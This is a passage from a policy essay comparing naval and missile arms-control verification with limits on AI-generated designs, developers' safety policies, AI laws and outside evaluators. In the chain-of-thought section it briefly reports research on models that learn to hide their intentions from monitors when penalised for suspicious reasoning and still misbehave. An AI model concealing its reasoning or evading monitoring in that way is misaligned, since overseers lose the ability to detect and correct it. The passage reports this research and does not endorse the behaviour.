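### Building up to the limit

The limits also became targets for designers. The 1922 ceiling for cruisers came from an existing British class, the Hawkins, and according to Naval Gazing (2018), it soon became the standard size for new cruisers. The conference had failed to agree on how many cruisers each navy could have, so the rivalry moved from battleships to cruisers until the 1930 treaty capped those as well.

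Designers looked for gaps in the treaties' definitions. The 1922 treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so a smaller one didn't count towards a navy's total. Japan designed the Ryūjō to fit under that limit, and the 1930 treaty closed the gap by counting carriers of any size. But it exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons. Japan then built torpedo boats of about that size with nearly the armament of a destroyer, which made them top-heavy. One of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in March 1934, and about 100 of its crew died. To fit heavy armament within the weight limit, the designers had given up stability, which the treaty didn't cover, much as an optimiser would.

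A numerical limit can also push engineers away from conventional designs. To save armour, the British put all three of the Nelson's main gun turrets in front of the bridge, an arrangement no earlier British battleship had used. An AI generator with a strict weight limit would probably produce stranger shapes than one without, so a cap on size or power can't replace a rule that designs be conventional or inspectable.

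### Ships heavier than their papers

Some navies gave false weights. These figures are approximate. Germany had not signed the 1922 treaty but had accepted similar limits in separate agreements with Britain.

| Ship | Declared weight (tons) | Actual weight (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorizia, Italian cruiser | 10,000 | 11,700 | 17% |
| Mogami, Japanese cruiser | 8,500 | 11,000 | 29% |
| Admiral Hipper, German cruiser | 10,000 | 14,000 | 40% |
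| Littorio, Italian battleship | 35,000 | 40,700 | 16% |
| Bismarck, German battleship | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |

No treaty gave foreign inspectors the right to board a ship. Instead, the 1922 treaty required each navy to report a new capital ship's weight, waterline length (L), beam (B, its width) and draught (T, its depth in the water). These figures allow a rough check, because a ship weighs as much as the water it pushes aside. With lengths in feet, the weight in tons is

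W = L × B × T × C / 35

where C is the share of the surrounding box that the hull fills, and 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh about a ton. A battleship 790 feet long and 118 feet wide, with a draught of 28 feet and C = 0.56, weighs about 41,800 tons. If its owner reports a draught of 23.5 feet, the formula gives 35,000. A rival can estimate length and beam from a photograph, but the draught is under water and changes as the ship burns fuel. A lie of four and a half feet can therefore hide nearly 7,000 tons.

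An explosion damaged the Italian ship Gorizia in 1936, and it went into dry dock at Gibraltar. British officers there could see the whole hull and concluded that the ship was well over the 1922 treaty's weight limit. This chance inspection came about five years after Italy had completed the ship and only months before the treaty ended.

Other excess weight came from a generous reading of the rules. The treaty let navies add up to 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against aircraft and submarines. The United States used this clause for the Lexington and Saratoga, two carriers it was still converting from unfinished battlecruisers. It listed them at 33,000 tons each when they weighed about 36,000.

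The cheating did limited damage. An extra 16% of weight can allow thicker armour or more speed, but the Littorio was still much smaller than the battleships the powers had planned in 1921. A limit can still stop navies from doubling the size of their ships even if they exceed it by a fifth.

### The escalator and Japan's exit

The 1930 treaty limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines only for the United States, Britain and Japan, because France and Italy didn't accept that part. Britain worried about what the French and Italians might build, so the negotiators added an escalator clause, which let any of the three exceed its tonnage limit if an outside country's new ships threatened its security. A country using the clause had to state the increase and the reasons, and the other two could then make proportionate increases.

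An escalator clause makes a limit easier to agree to, since no country has to choose between obeying it and being outgunned. It also keeps the response smaller than the permanent retaliation in the repeated game. But it means a country outside the treaty can raise the limit for every member.

Japan wanted the same total tonnage as Britain and the United States. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice required to end the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, and under the treaty's terms one country's notice ended it for all five signatories at the end of 1936. Japan left the next London naval conference in January 1936 when Britain and the United States refused to accept equal tonnage.

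Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty that March. It kept limits on individual ships but not the caps on total tonnage that had caused the quarrel with Japan. It also required much more disclosure. At least four months before starting a ship, a navy had to tell the others the ship's weight, dimensions, engine power, speed and guns, and they had to keep this information confidential.

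The new treaty had two escalator clauses. One would raise the limit on battleship guns from 14 inches to 16 if any of the 1922 signatories failed to accept the 14-inch limit by April 1937, and Japan did not accept it. Britain, which had relied most on the lower limit, had already ordered 14-inch guns for its next battleships and kept them to avoid delay, while the United States switched to 16-inch guns.

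The second escalator applied if an outside country authorised or built a ship over the limits. A signatory could then exceed them too, after giving notice and consulting the others for three months. In early 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say, and they took that as sufficient reason to act. In June they used the escalator to raise the limit to 45,000 tons, but they had badly underestimated what Japan was building in secret. The Yamato, begun the previous November, weighed about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns that the Japanese navy officially called 16-inch.

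The 1922 treaty was in force for a little over 13 years, and its limit of 35,000 tons formally lasted until 1938. The treaty ended because Japan left, not because of cheating. Japan was dissatisfied with its share and hoped to offset a larger American fleet with individually superior ships. A state that can't match its rival in numbers has a special reason to reject limits on quality. Such a state resembles the close and hostile challenger in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, which takes risks for a chance at the lead.

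### Reading a rival's missile tests

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration and engine pressure to its engineers. A rival who intercepts this data, called telemetry, can learn what the missile can do. The SALT II agreement of 1979 allowed each superpower only one new type of intercontinental missile. According to *Violating SALT*, a Cold War commentary by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the Soviet Union encrypted more than 90% of the telemetry from its SS-X-25, which kept the Americans from confirming whether the missile was a second new type.

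START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, largely prohibited this. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* sets out the rules. The country conducting a test had to broadcast its telemetry openly and, within 50 days, give the other side tapes of everything it had broadcast. It also had to explain how the data were arranged and, if asked, sell the other side the equipment to play the tapes. A country that received an unreadable tape had 45 days to object, and the sender then had 30 days to explain or replace it.

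The testing country also had to provide a record of the missile's acceleration, from which analysts could estimate its payload. An accelerometer on a missile registers the push of the engine but not gravity, so if the engine's thrust is F and the measured acceleration is a, the mass is

m = F/a

Suppose the last stage has a thrust of 60,000 newtons and accelerates at 40 metres per second squared just before it burns out. Its total mass at that moment is 1,500 kg. If the empty stage weighs 500 kg, the payload is 1,000 kg, which limits how many warheads the missile can carry. Analysts could also count how many times the missile released a warhead or simulated releasing one.

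There were narrow exceptions. Each side could encrypt data from two flights a year of one existing type of missile, but only data about the front section after it had separated. Each side could also record data on board during re-entry, when hot gas around the warhead blocks radio signals, but had to hand over any recording it recovered.

American intelligence wanted both the broadcasts and the tapes, because tapes could fill gaps in the intercepted broadcasts and interceptions could expose doctored tapes. The NRO, which runs US spy satellites, described what it could collect from Soviet tests as "adequate but not robust" in its memo *Telemetry Signal Parameters*.

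The telemetry rules were a form of inspectability requirement. They left designers free to choose any engine or guidance system, as long as a rival's analysts could follow what the missile did in flight. The requirement was only partial, since the analysts could trace payload and warhead releases without learning how the guidance computer worked. It also didn't require a country to take measurements, though a country that took none still had to supply an acceleration record based on its own estimates. In practice, engineers need flight data to develop a missile, so the treaty mostly required countries to share data they already had.

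### From nearly every test to a chosen few

START I expired in December 2009 after 15 years in operation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and required much less disclosure of missile telemetry. Each country decided before a launch whether to consider sharing the data. The treaty annex, which the Defense Department has published, bans encryption on those launches but allows "any method of denying access" on all the others. It also excludes data from re-entry vehicles and doesn't mention the acceleration record.

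New START capped the launches on which each side would share data at five a year, and a joint commission chose the number annually. *Land and Sea Exchange*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the two countries agreed to share data on one launch each for 2012. A country that tests ten missiles and shares data on one can choose which test its rival learns about.

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* attributes the change to the fact that New START didn't limit new types of missile, so neither side needed full telemetry to check compliance. PIR Center (2021), a Russian research institute, adds that the US Senate wanted some telemetry to build confidence, and that sharing data from only a few launches kept it from helping American missile defence. Critics such as the Heritage Foundation, in *New START*, thought it reasonable to expect verification at least as thorough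 as START I's.

This is a mixed case by the criteria for telling learning from erosion. The negotiators were consistent in dropping a check along with the limit it served. But reading data from each other's missile tests was also valuable in itself, and once sharing it became a gesture of goodwill, it was easy to stop. In February 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending New START. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) calls the move legally invalid and finds Russia in breach of its duty to exchange telemetry.

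New START expired in February 2026. President Trump had turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing its central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). No treaty now requires the United States or Russia to share telemetry, and either may encrypt all of it. A separate 1988 agreement covers advance notice of launches, but the notices contain no flight data.

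### What would carry over to AI-generated designs

| | Naval treaties | START I telemetry rules |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Rivals could see a ship's size but not weigh it | Rivals could intercept signals and compare them with tapes |
| Military value of a breach | More armour or speed in ships that took years to build | Concealed a missile's abilities without improving them |
| Exit terms | Two years' notice, no earlier than the end of 1936 | Six months' notice |
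| Parties | Five, then three from 1936 | Two main rivals |

AI-generated designs would be much harder to observe. A battleship takes years to build in an open shipyard, and a long-range missile needs test flights over thousands of kilometres, during which a rival's ships and satellites can pick up its signals. A generator can test a chip or a molecule in simulation without emitting signals, and the finished object may look like any other. Violations could therefore go undetected for far longer than the five years it took to catch the Gorizia, which would weaken the threat of retaliation.

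States could agree to exchange design files, as they exchanged tapes of missile performance under START I. But a design file, unlike a tape, contains most of what a rival needs to copy the product. START I barred the receiving country from publishing the data, as the State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* explains. A similar clause might keep dangerous plans off the internet, but it wouldn't stop the rival from using them. States could protect their secrets by sharing only test results, but these would leave out untested hazards.

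A breach would also gain a state more than encrypting telemetry did, because it would improve the weapon itself. If the limits reduce performance by 20%, a state that secretly builds the best design has a 25% advantage over a compliant rival (100 units of performance against 80). It could put that design into thousands of drones, whereas Italy had only a few oversized battleships.

Exit terms might be less of a problem. Japan's naval architects worked on the Yamato while the 1922 treaty was in force, which was legal because the treaty limited shipbuilding but did not restrict design work. A country that prepares this way starts ahead when the notice period ends. Generators would shrink that head start, because a rival could produce an unrestricted design within days of receiving notice. This would help only if both sides had comparable generators and the product took a long time to build.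 Designing quickly would not protect a rival against software, which a state can deploy as soon as it leaves the agreement.

The number of parties is a more serious difficulty. One outsider was enough to undo the naval limits, and many more countries and companies can run a design generator than could build a battleship in 1936. Unequal rivals also find it hard to agree on numbers. China has just over 600 nuclear warheads against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and so has less reason to accept limits, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A design-space restriction avoids part of this dispute because it applies equally to everyone and doesn't fix the size of anyone's arsenal. The 1936 treaty gives this some support, since three countries agreed on ship design after the attempt to agree on fleet sizes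 had failed.

The parties would also have to agree on what they were limiting. The naval powers had a precise definition of a ton and still disagreed in practice about 3,000 tons. There is no such unit for how inspectable a design is, and each state would have its own reviewers, who might be too willing to judge their own country's designs inspectable.

Design limits agreed between rival states would suit large machines that a few states build slowly and test in the open, such as missiles, warships and aircraft. Even with these machines, a rival could check size and performance far more easily than whether anyone understood the design. For chips, molecules and software, states would first need a way to see what the others were making.

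## What competition has done to AI developers' commitments and AI laws

AI developers and legislators have adopted limits on AI and since loosened several of them. None of these limits is a general design-space restriction. Developers' safety policies mostly concern what a model could help people do, and AI laws mostly concern how people use a model or what its developer must disclose. But these limits are the most direct evidence of how long a restriction on AI lasts when competitors could soon catch up.

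Many of these limits are promises. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and most such measures are voluntary. Typically, a company promises not to release a model that could do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, without certain safeguards. A company that breaks the promise mostly risks its reputation.

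### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are.

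OpenAI's announcement summarised the clause as "we may adjust our requirements", a line that drew criticism, Fortune (2025) reported. There is a reasonable case for the clause, because if a rival already sells the same dangerous help without safeguards, a company that keeps its own safeguards loses customers and prevents little harm. The clause also requires OpenAI to publicly disclose any relaxation of its requirements.

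The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals become more careless. Suppose one unprotected model creates a 10% chance of catastrophe each year. A second might add only one percentage point, because most people who would misuse it already have the first. If four companies follow the first, each reasoning that its own model adds only one point, the risk reaches 14%. The promise to stay safer than the rival doesn't help much either, since a company can keep it by being slightly safer than the worst rival.

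Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When its safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much weight they give that risk.

### Anthropic's policy before and after 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in effect from May 2025, described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide, the company would pause training any equally capable model. As a last resort, it would delete the model it could not secure.

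A footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay safer than the rival.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The table compares the May 2025 version with the one that took effect in July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

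| | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Required before training or deployment | Company plans, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| Pausing | Required if safeguards fall short | Required in two situations that depend on rivals; otherwise Anthropic would "strongly consider" it |
| Careless rivals | Might justify lower safeguards | A reason not to promise the stricter measures alone |
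| Outside review of risk | Expert advice, and a yearly check of procedures | Full review if a highly capable model's risk report has significant redactions |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements, such as protecting a model from the most capable foreign intelligence agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's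 purpose.

Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Under the old footnote, Anthropic would have relaxed its commitments only after a rival had passed a threshold or was about to. But it gave up the broader promise because it expected rivals to behave badly, and, as in the repeated game, that expectation can be enough to end restraint.

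Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI. The change was therefore smaller in practice than it sounds, but GovAI's first reaction was still rather negative. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic can't.

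Anthropic had also been loosening the policy in smaller steps, according to its change log. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it stopped promising to define the tests for each danger level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first put its stronger security standard into effect, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to a model. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some were good. For example, testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

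The same process has sometimes tightened the policy, which is one sign that a relaxation reflects learning. Anthropic has added new danger thresholds, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to oversee the company's mission, the power to request outside reviews. The Trust and the board must also approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. But most of the tightening since 2025 concerns disclosure and review, while the main commitment Anthropic gave up limited what it could build.

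### The gap in the conditional promises

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Until it can, it must delay development for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic must match them.

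Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Competition puts the most pressure on a safeguard in such a race, but Anthropic promises only to consider a pause in that case. A design-space restriction with the same conditions would bind a firm that had a comfortable lead or careful rivals, but would lapse when a careless rival caught up.

Anthropic may soon have to apply these promises. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before said that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold. The company declared the threshold met even under a narrower definition, adopted in July, that does not count AI assistance which merely keeps progress from slowing.

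### What a company will do alone

Later that month Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law to slow the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies can also start a "race to the top", in which a company known for a responsible practice attracts staff and rivals copy the practice to compete for them. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way to spread inexpensive safeguards, but it is less likely to work for a restriction that makes the product worse, because the same companies also compete for customers.

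Anthropic also took some steps by itself. It will delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post. And for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future ones. The law that Amodei proposes would make this second wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic accepts alone only about 16 to 23% of the wait it would accept if its competitors were bound too. This comparison covers one company and one rule, and Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, but it is a rare measure of how much competition reduces a voluntary restriction.

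In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. A 14-day wait for each generation would add at most 84 days in total.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a longer pause would cost. Many people in the industry want governments to be able to impose such a pause. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary.

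### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many AI models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading these steps gives a person or a second AI model a chance to notice that the model is planning to cheat. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations asked developers to preserve this chance. A commitment to do so would resemble an inspectability rule, but it would apply to the model's reasoning rather than to the designs it produces. It would also be imperfect, since models sometimes leave out what influenced an answer.

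Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile because that reasoning is readable only as a by-product of how developers currently train models. If training rewards only correct answers, the reasoning may drift into a shorthand that people can't follow. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions and misbehave anyway, as an OpenAI experiment had found earlier that year. Developers could also build models that reason in internal numbers without writing their reasoning down.

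In that last case, competition would work against the commitment. Suppose a model that reasons without text costs 6 cents per answer instead of 10. A company that sells 100 million answers a day would save $4 million a day, or almost $1.5 billion a year, by switching to it. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They did not ask for a ban on models that reason without text.

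OpenAI took up part of the request. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues tested how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and the training then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability much. A developer could sometimes replace a large model with a smaller one that reasoned for longer, performed about as well and was easier to monitor. The smaller model used more computing power, a performance penalty the researchers called a "monitorability tax".

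Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less readable by accident. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given its scoring software access to the written reasoning in about 8% of one kind of training for its Claude Mythos Preview model. That could have taught the model to write reasoning that scored well, a risk Korbak and colleagues had warned about. Nobody had decided to drop the safeguard, so a promise alone would not have prevented the error.

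Developers give up little by keeping a model's reasoning readable as long as writing out the steps also helps it solve hard problems. They will face serious pressure to drop the commitment if a rival's model does equally well without reasoning in text.

### Leaving data out of biological models

The nearest thing to a design-space restriction on a working generator is in Evo 2, a model that proposes new DNA sequences. The non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released it in February 2025 after training it on DNA from a wide range of organisms. They left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data so that the model would be poor at designing them. This restriction is built into the generator, but it only limits the subject of a design, so Evo 2 can still propose a harmless sequence that no biologist can explain.

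The exclusion mainly hinders people who study the excluded viruses or work on vaccines. Most users, such as those designing industrial enzymes, don't need those viruses, so competing developers gain little by dropping the exclusion. This may be why it has caused so little conflict.

Excluding data from training is much weaker as a barrier. Evo 2 is an open model, so anyone can download it and train it further, and researchers have reported that further training can restore some of what the developers left out. Other developers don't have to exclude data either. EvolutionaryScale, which makes protein models, also filtered the data for the open version of its ESM3 model, but such cases are unusual. In a survey of roughly 370 biological AI models in early 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that only about 3% had any safeguards. Many of the rest are probably too specialised to be dangerous,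 so the figure overstates the neglect. Still, a single capable open model trained without the exclusion would defeat its purpose.

### The EU's high-risk duties

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or control safety in medical devices. Providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that a person overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits and interpret its output correctly. This oversight requirement is fairly close to an inspectability rule, but it covers the system's use and not the inner workings of everything the system designs.

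The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most listed uses, and a year later for AI inside products that already had their own safety rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that complex rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. The European Commission refused. In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's economic decline, also called for a delay, and in November the Commission proposed one.

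The official reason for the proposal was partly practical. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following detailed technical standards, but the bodies writing them were late. Without the standards, a careful company might spend heavily and still not know whether it had complied. Civil-society groups objected that the proposal weakened people's rights to please industry. The official reason and the objection could both be valid, since the lack of standards justifies delaying the requirements until the standards are ready, but not reducing those requirements.

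The European Commission wanted the start date to depend partly on when the standards were ready. The European Parliament and the member states' governments preferred fixed dates, and in May 2026 negotiators agreed on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Fixed dates avoid the weakness of the 737 MAX deadlines, which moved whenever Boeing fell behind. The changes also extended some paperwork relief from small companies to somewhat larger ones.

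The 12-to-16-month delay will have a lasting effect, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly. Companies can therefore gain exemptions for systems they release during the delay. As of December 2026, the high-risk duties are still a year away, so there has been little in this part of the Act for the Brussels effect to spread. But competition has not pushed back the whole law, since the delay did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025.

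### Overriding American state laws

The United States has no comparable federal law, so the states have written their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This gives developers' promises some legal force, but each developer writes its own framework and may change it as long as the developer publishes its reasons. Anthropic uses a separate compliance document for such laws, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

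Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws:

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal duties in exchange | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most AI laws | None | Senate removed it, 99 votes to 1 |
| House draft, June 2026 | Three-year ban on laws aimed at developing AI models | Large developers must address and disclose catastrophic risks | Apparently not enacted |
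| Senate draft, September 2026 | Would override state AI laws | Duty of care, and a federal power to block unsafe models | Apparently not enacted |

Supporters of the ten-year ban warned that without it the United States would lose an AI arms race to China, Abiri writes. Companies made similar arguments, and Abiri quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri replies that leads in AI don't last. That reply defends laws like SB 53 better than it would defend a design-space restriction, because those laws require disclosure and don't forbid the best product.

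Aside from competition with China, supporters argue that a company operating nationwide would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and that a single federal standard could be both cheaper and stricter. But the 2025 bill would have removed the state rules without replacing them with a federal standard.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts and on how much the states want the money.

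The two drafts from 2026 offered more in return. The House draft, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, came from one Republican and one Democrat. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft went further and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

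Over sixteen months, the proposals moved from overriding state laws without offering anything in return to overriding them in exchange for a power that no state has. Competition with China did not steadily weaken what legislators were willing to propose, but passing any of these proposals has been harder. At the end of November 2026, Amodei was still offering an early outline of possible federal legislation, and the main safety rules for American developers were still state laws and the companies' own promises.

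## Enforcement that could hold the restriction

A company can change a safeguard that it has only promised to keep. A design-space restriction would be harder to drop if outsiders could inspect the company's work and reject it. They could do so at five checkpoints: the generator, the design file, fabrication, certification or sale, and insurance.

### The generator

Inspectors checking a generator would have to verify that the developer has installed the restriction, that users can't switch it off, and that the developer keeps no unrestricted copy. They would need access to the model, its logs and the staff for questioning. In late 2026 two AI developers began giving outsiders some of this access, but to assess the risks of general models, not to check a design restriction.

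In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company equipment, workspace and much the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious users. Evaluators therefore see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic has compared them to resident bank examiners, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

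Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in agreed categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that evaluators normally don't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

METR spent eleven weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders can't check the reasoning.

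Anthropic had even more power over an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and that they changed none of their conclusions. 春夏冬 reports that the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but thought this was mainly because its models had limited abilities, not because its safeguards worked. So Anthropic has allowed an unwelcome finding to be published at least once.

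OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Six people for four months | Six-week pilot |
| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
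| Further limit on publication | None disclosed | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the figures for METR's effort, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives those for Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

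*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them.

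Of these limits, the one on internal models would most damage a design-space restriction, because a firm would keep an unrestricted generator in-house. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a regulator or a rival would learn nothing from that.

This kind of inspection is cheap for the developer. METR's eleven-week inspection took about half a year of one person's work. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of the models, which protects its independence but won't fund inspections at every developer. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic would like a pooled fund or governments to pay in the long run, but for now directly funds evaluation work by the consulting firm Accenture.

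In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone is ready to audit these companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore argues that the evidence should be public. Checking a design restriction is somewhat easier, since an evaluator can ask the generator for a forbidden design and see whether it produces one. But no evaluator will check a generator that someone has downloaded and runs at home.

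### The design file

Reviewers of a finished design usually can't tell which generator produced it. The file describes shapes, materials and connections, and an engineer can delete any note of its origin or redraw the design in another program. Two generators may also produce the same design because both are bound by the same specification and physics. A developer could hide a watermark in choices that don't affect performance, such as the order of parts in the file. But converting the file to another format may erase the watermark, and a firm that wants to escape the rule will use a generator that doesn't add one.

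Software that inferred a design's generator from its style would wrongly flag many honest firms' designs. Suppose 200 of 10,000 designs come from a forbidden generator, and the software flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 180 designs correctly and 490 wrongly, so almost three-quarters of its flags are wrong. Even correctly identifying the generator would reveal little about a design's safety, because an unrestricted generator can design an ordinary bracket, and a simple genetic algorithm produced Thompson's tone detector in 1996.

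A rule on the artefact is easier to enforce because reviewers can examine the evidence directly. They only have to decide whether they can trace the design, and a firm gains nothing by lying about its software. But the plans already exist by the time reviewers see them.

The reviewers could work for a classification society, a government laboratory or a licensed engineering firm. They would need drawings, calculations, the designer's explanation and the right to run their own simulations. If two reviewers spend ten days each at $1,500 a day, a review costs $30,000. That adds 3 cents per phone for a run of a million phones, but $600 per pump for a run of 50 specialised pumps.

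### Testing whether reviewers can follow a design

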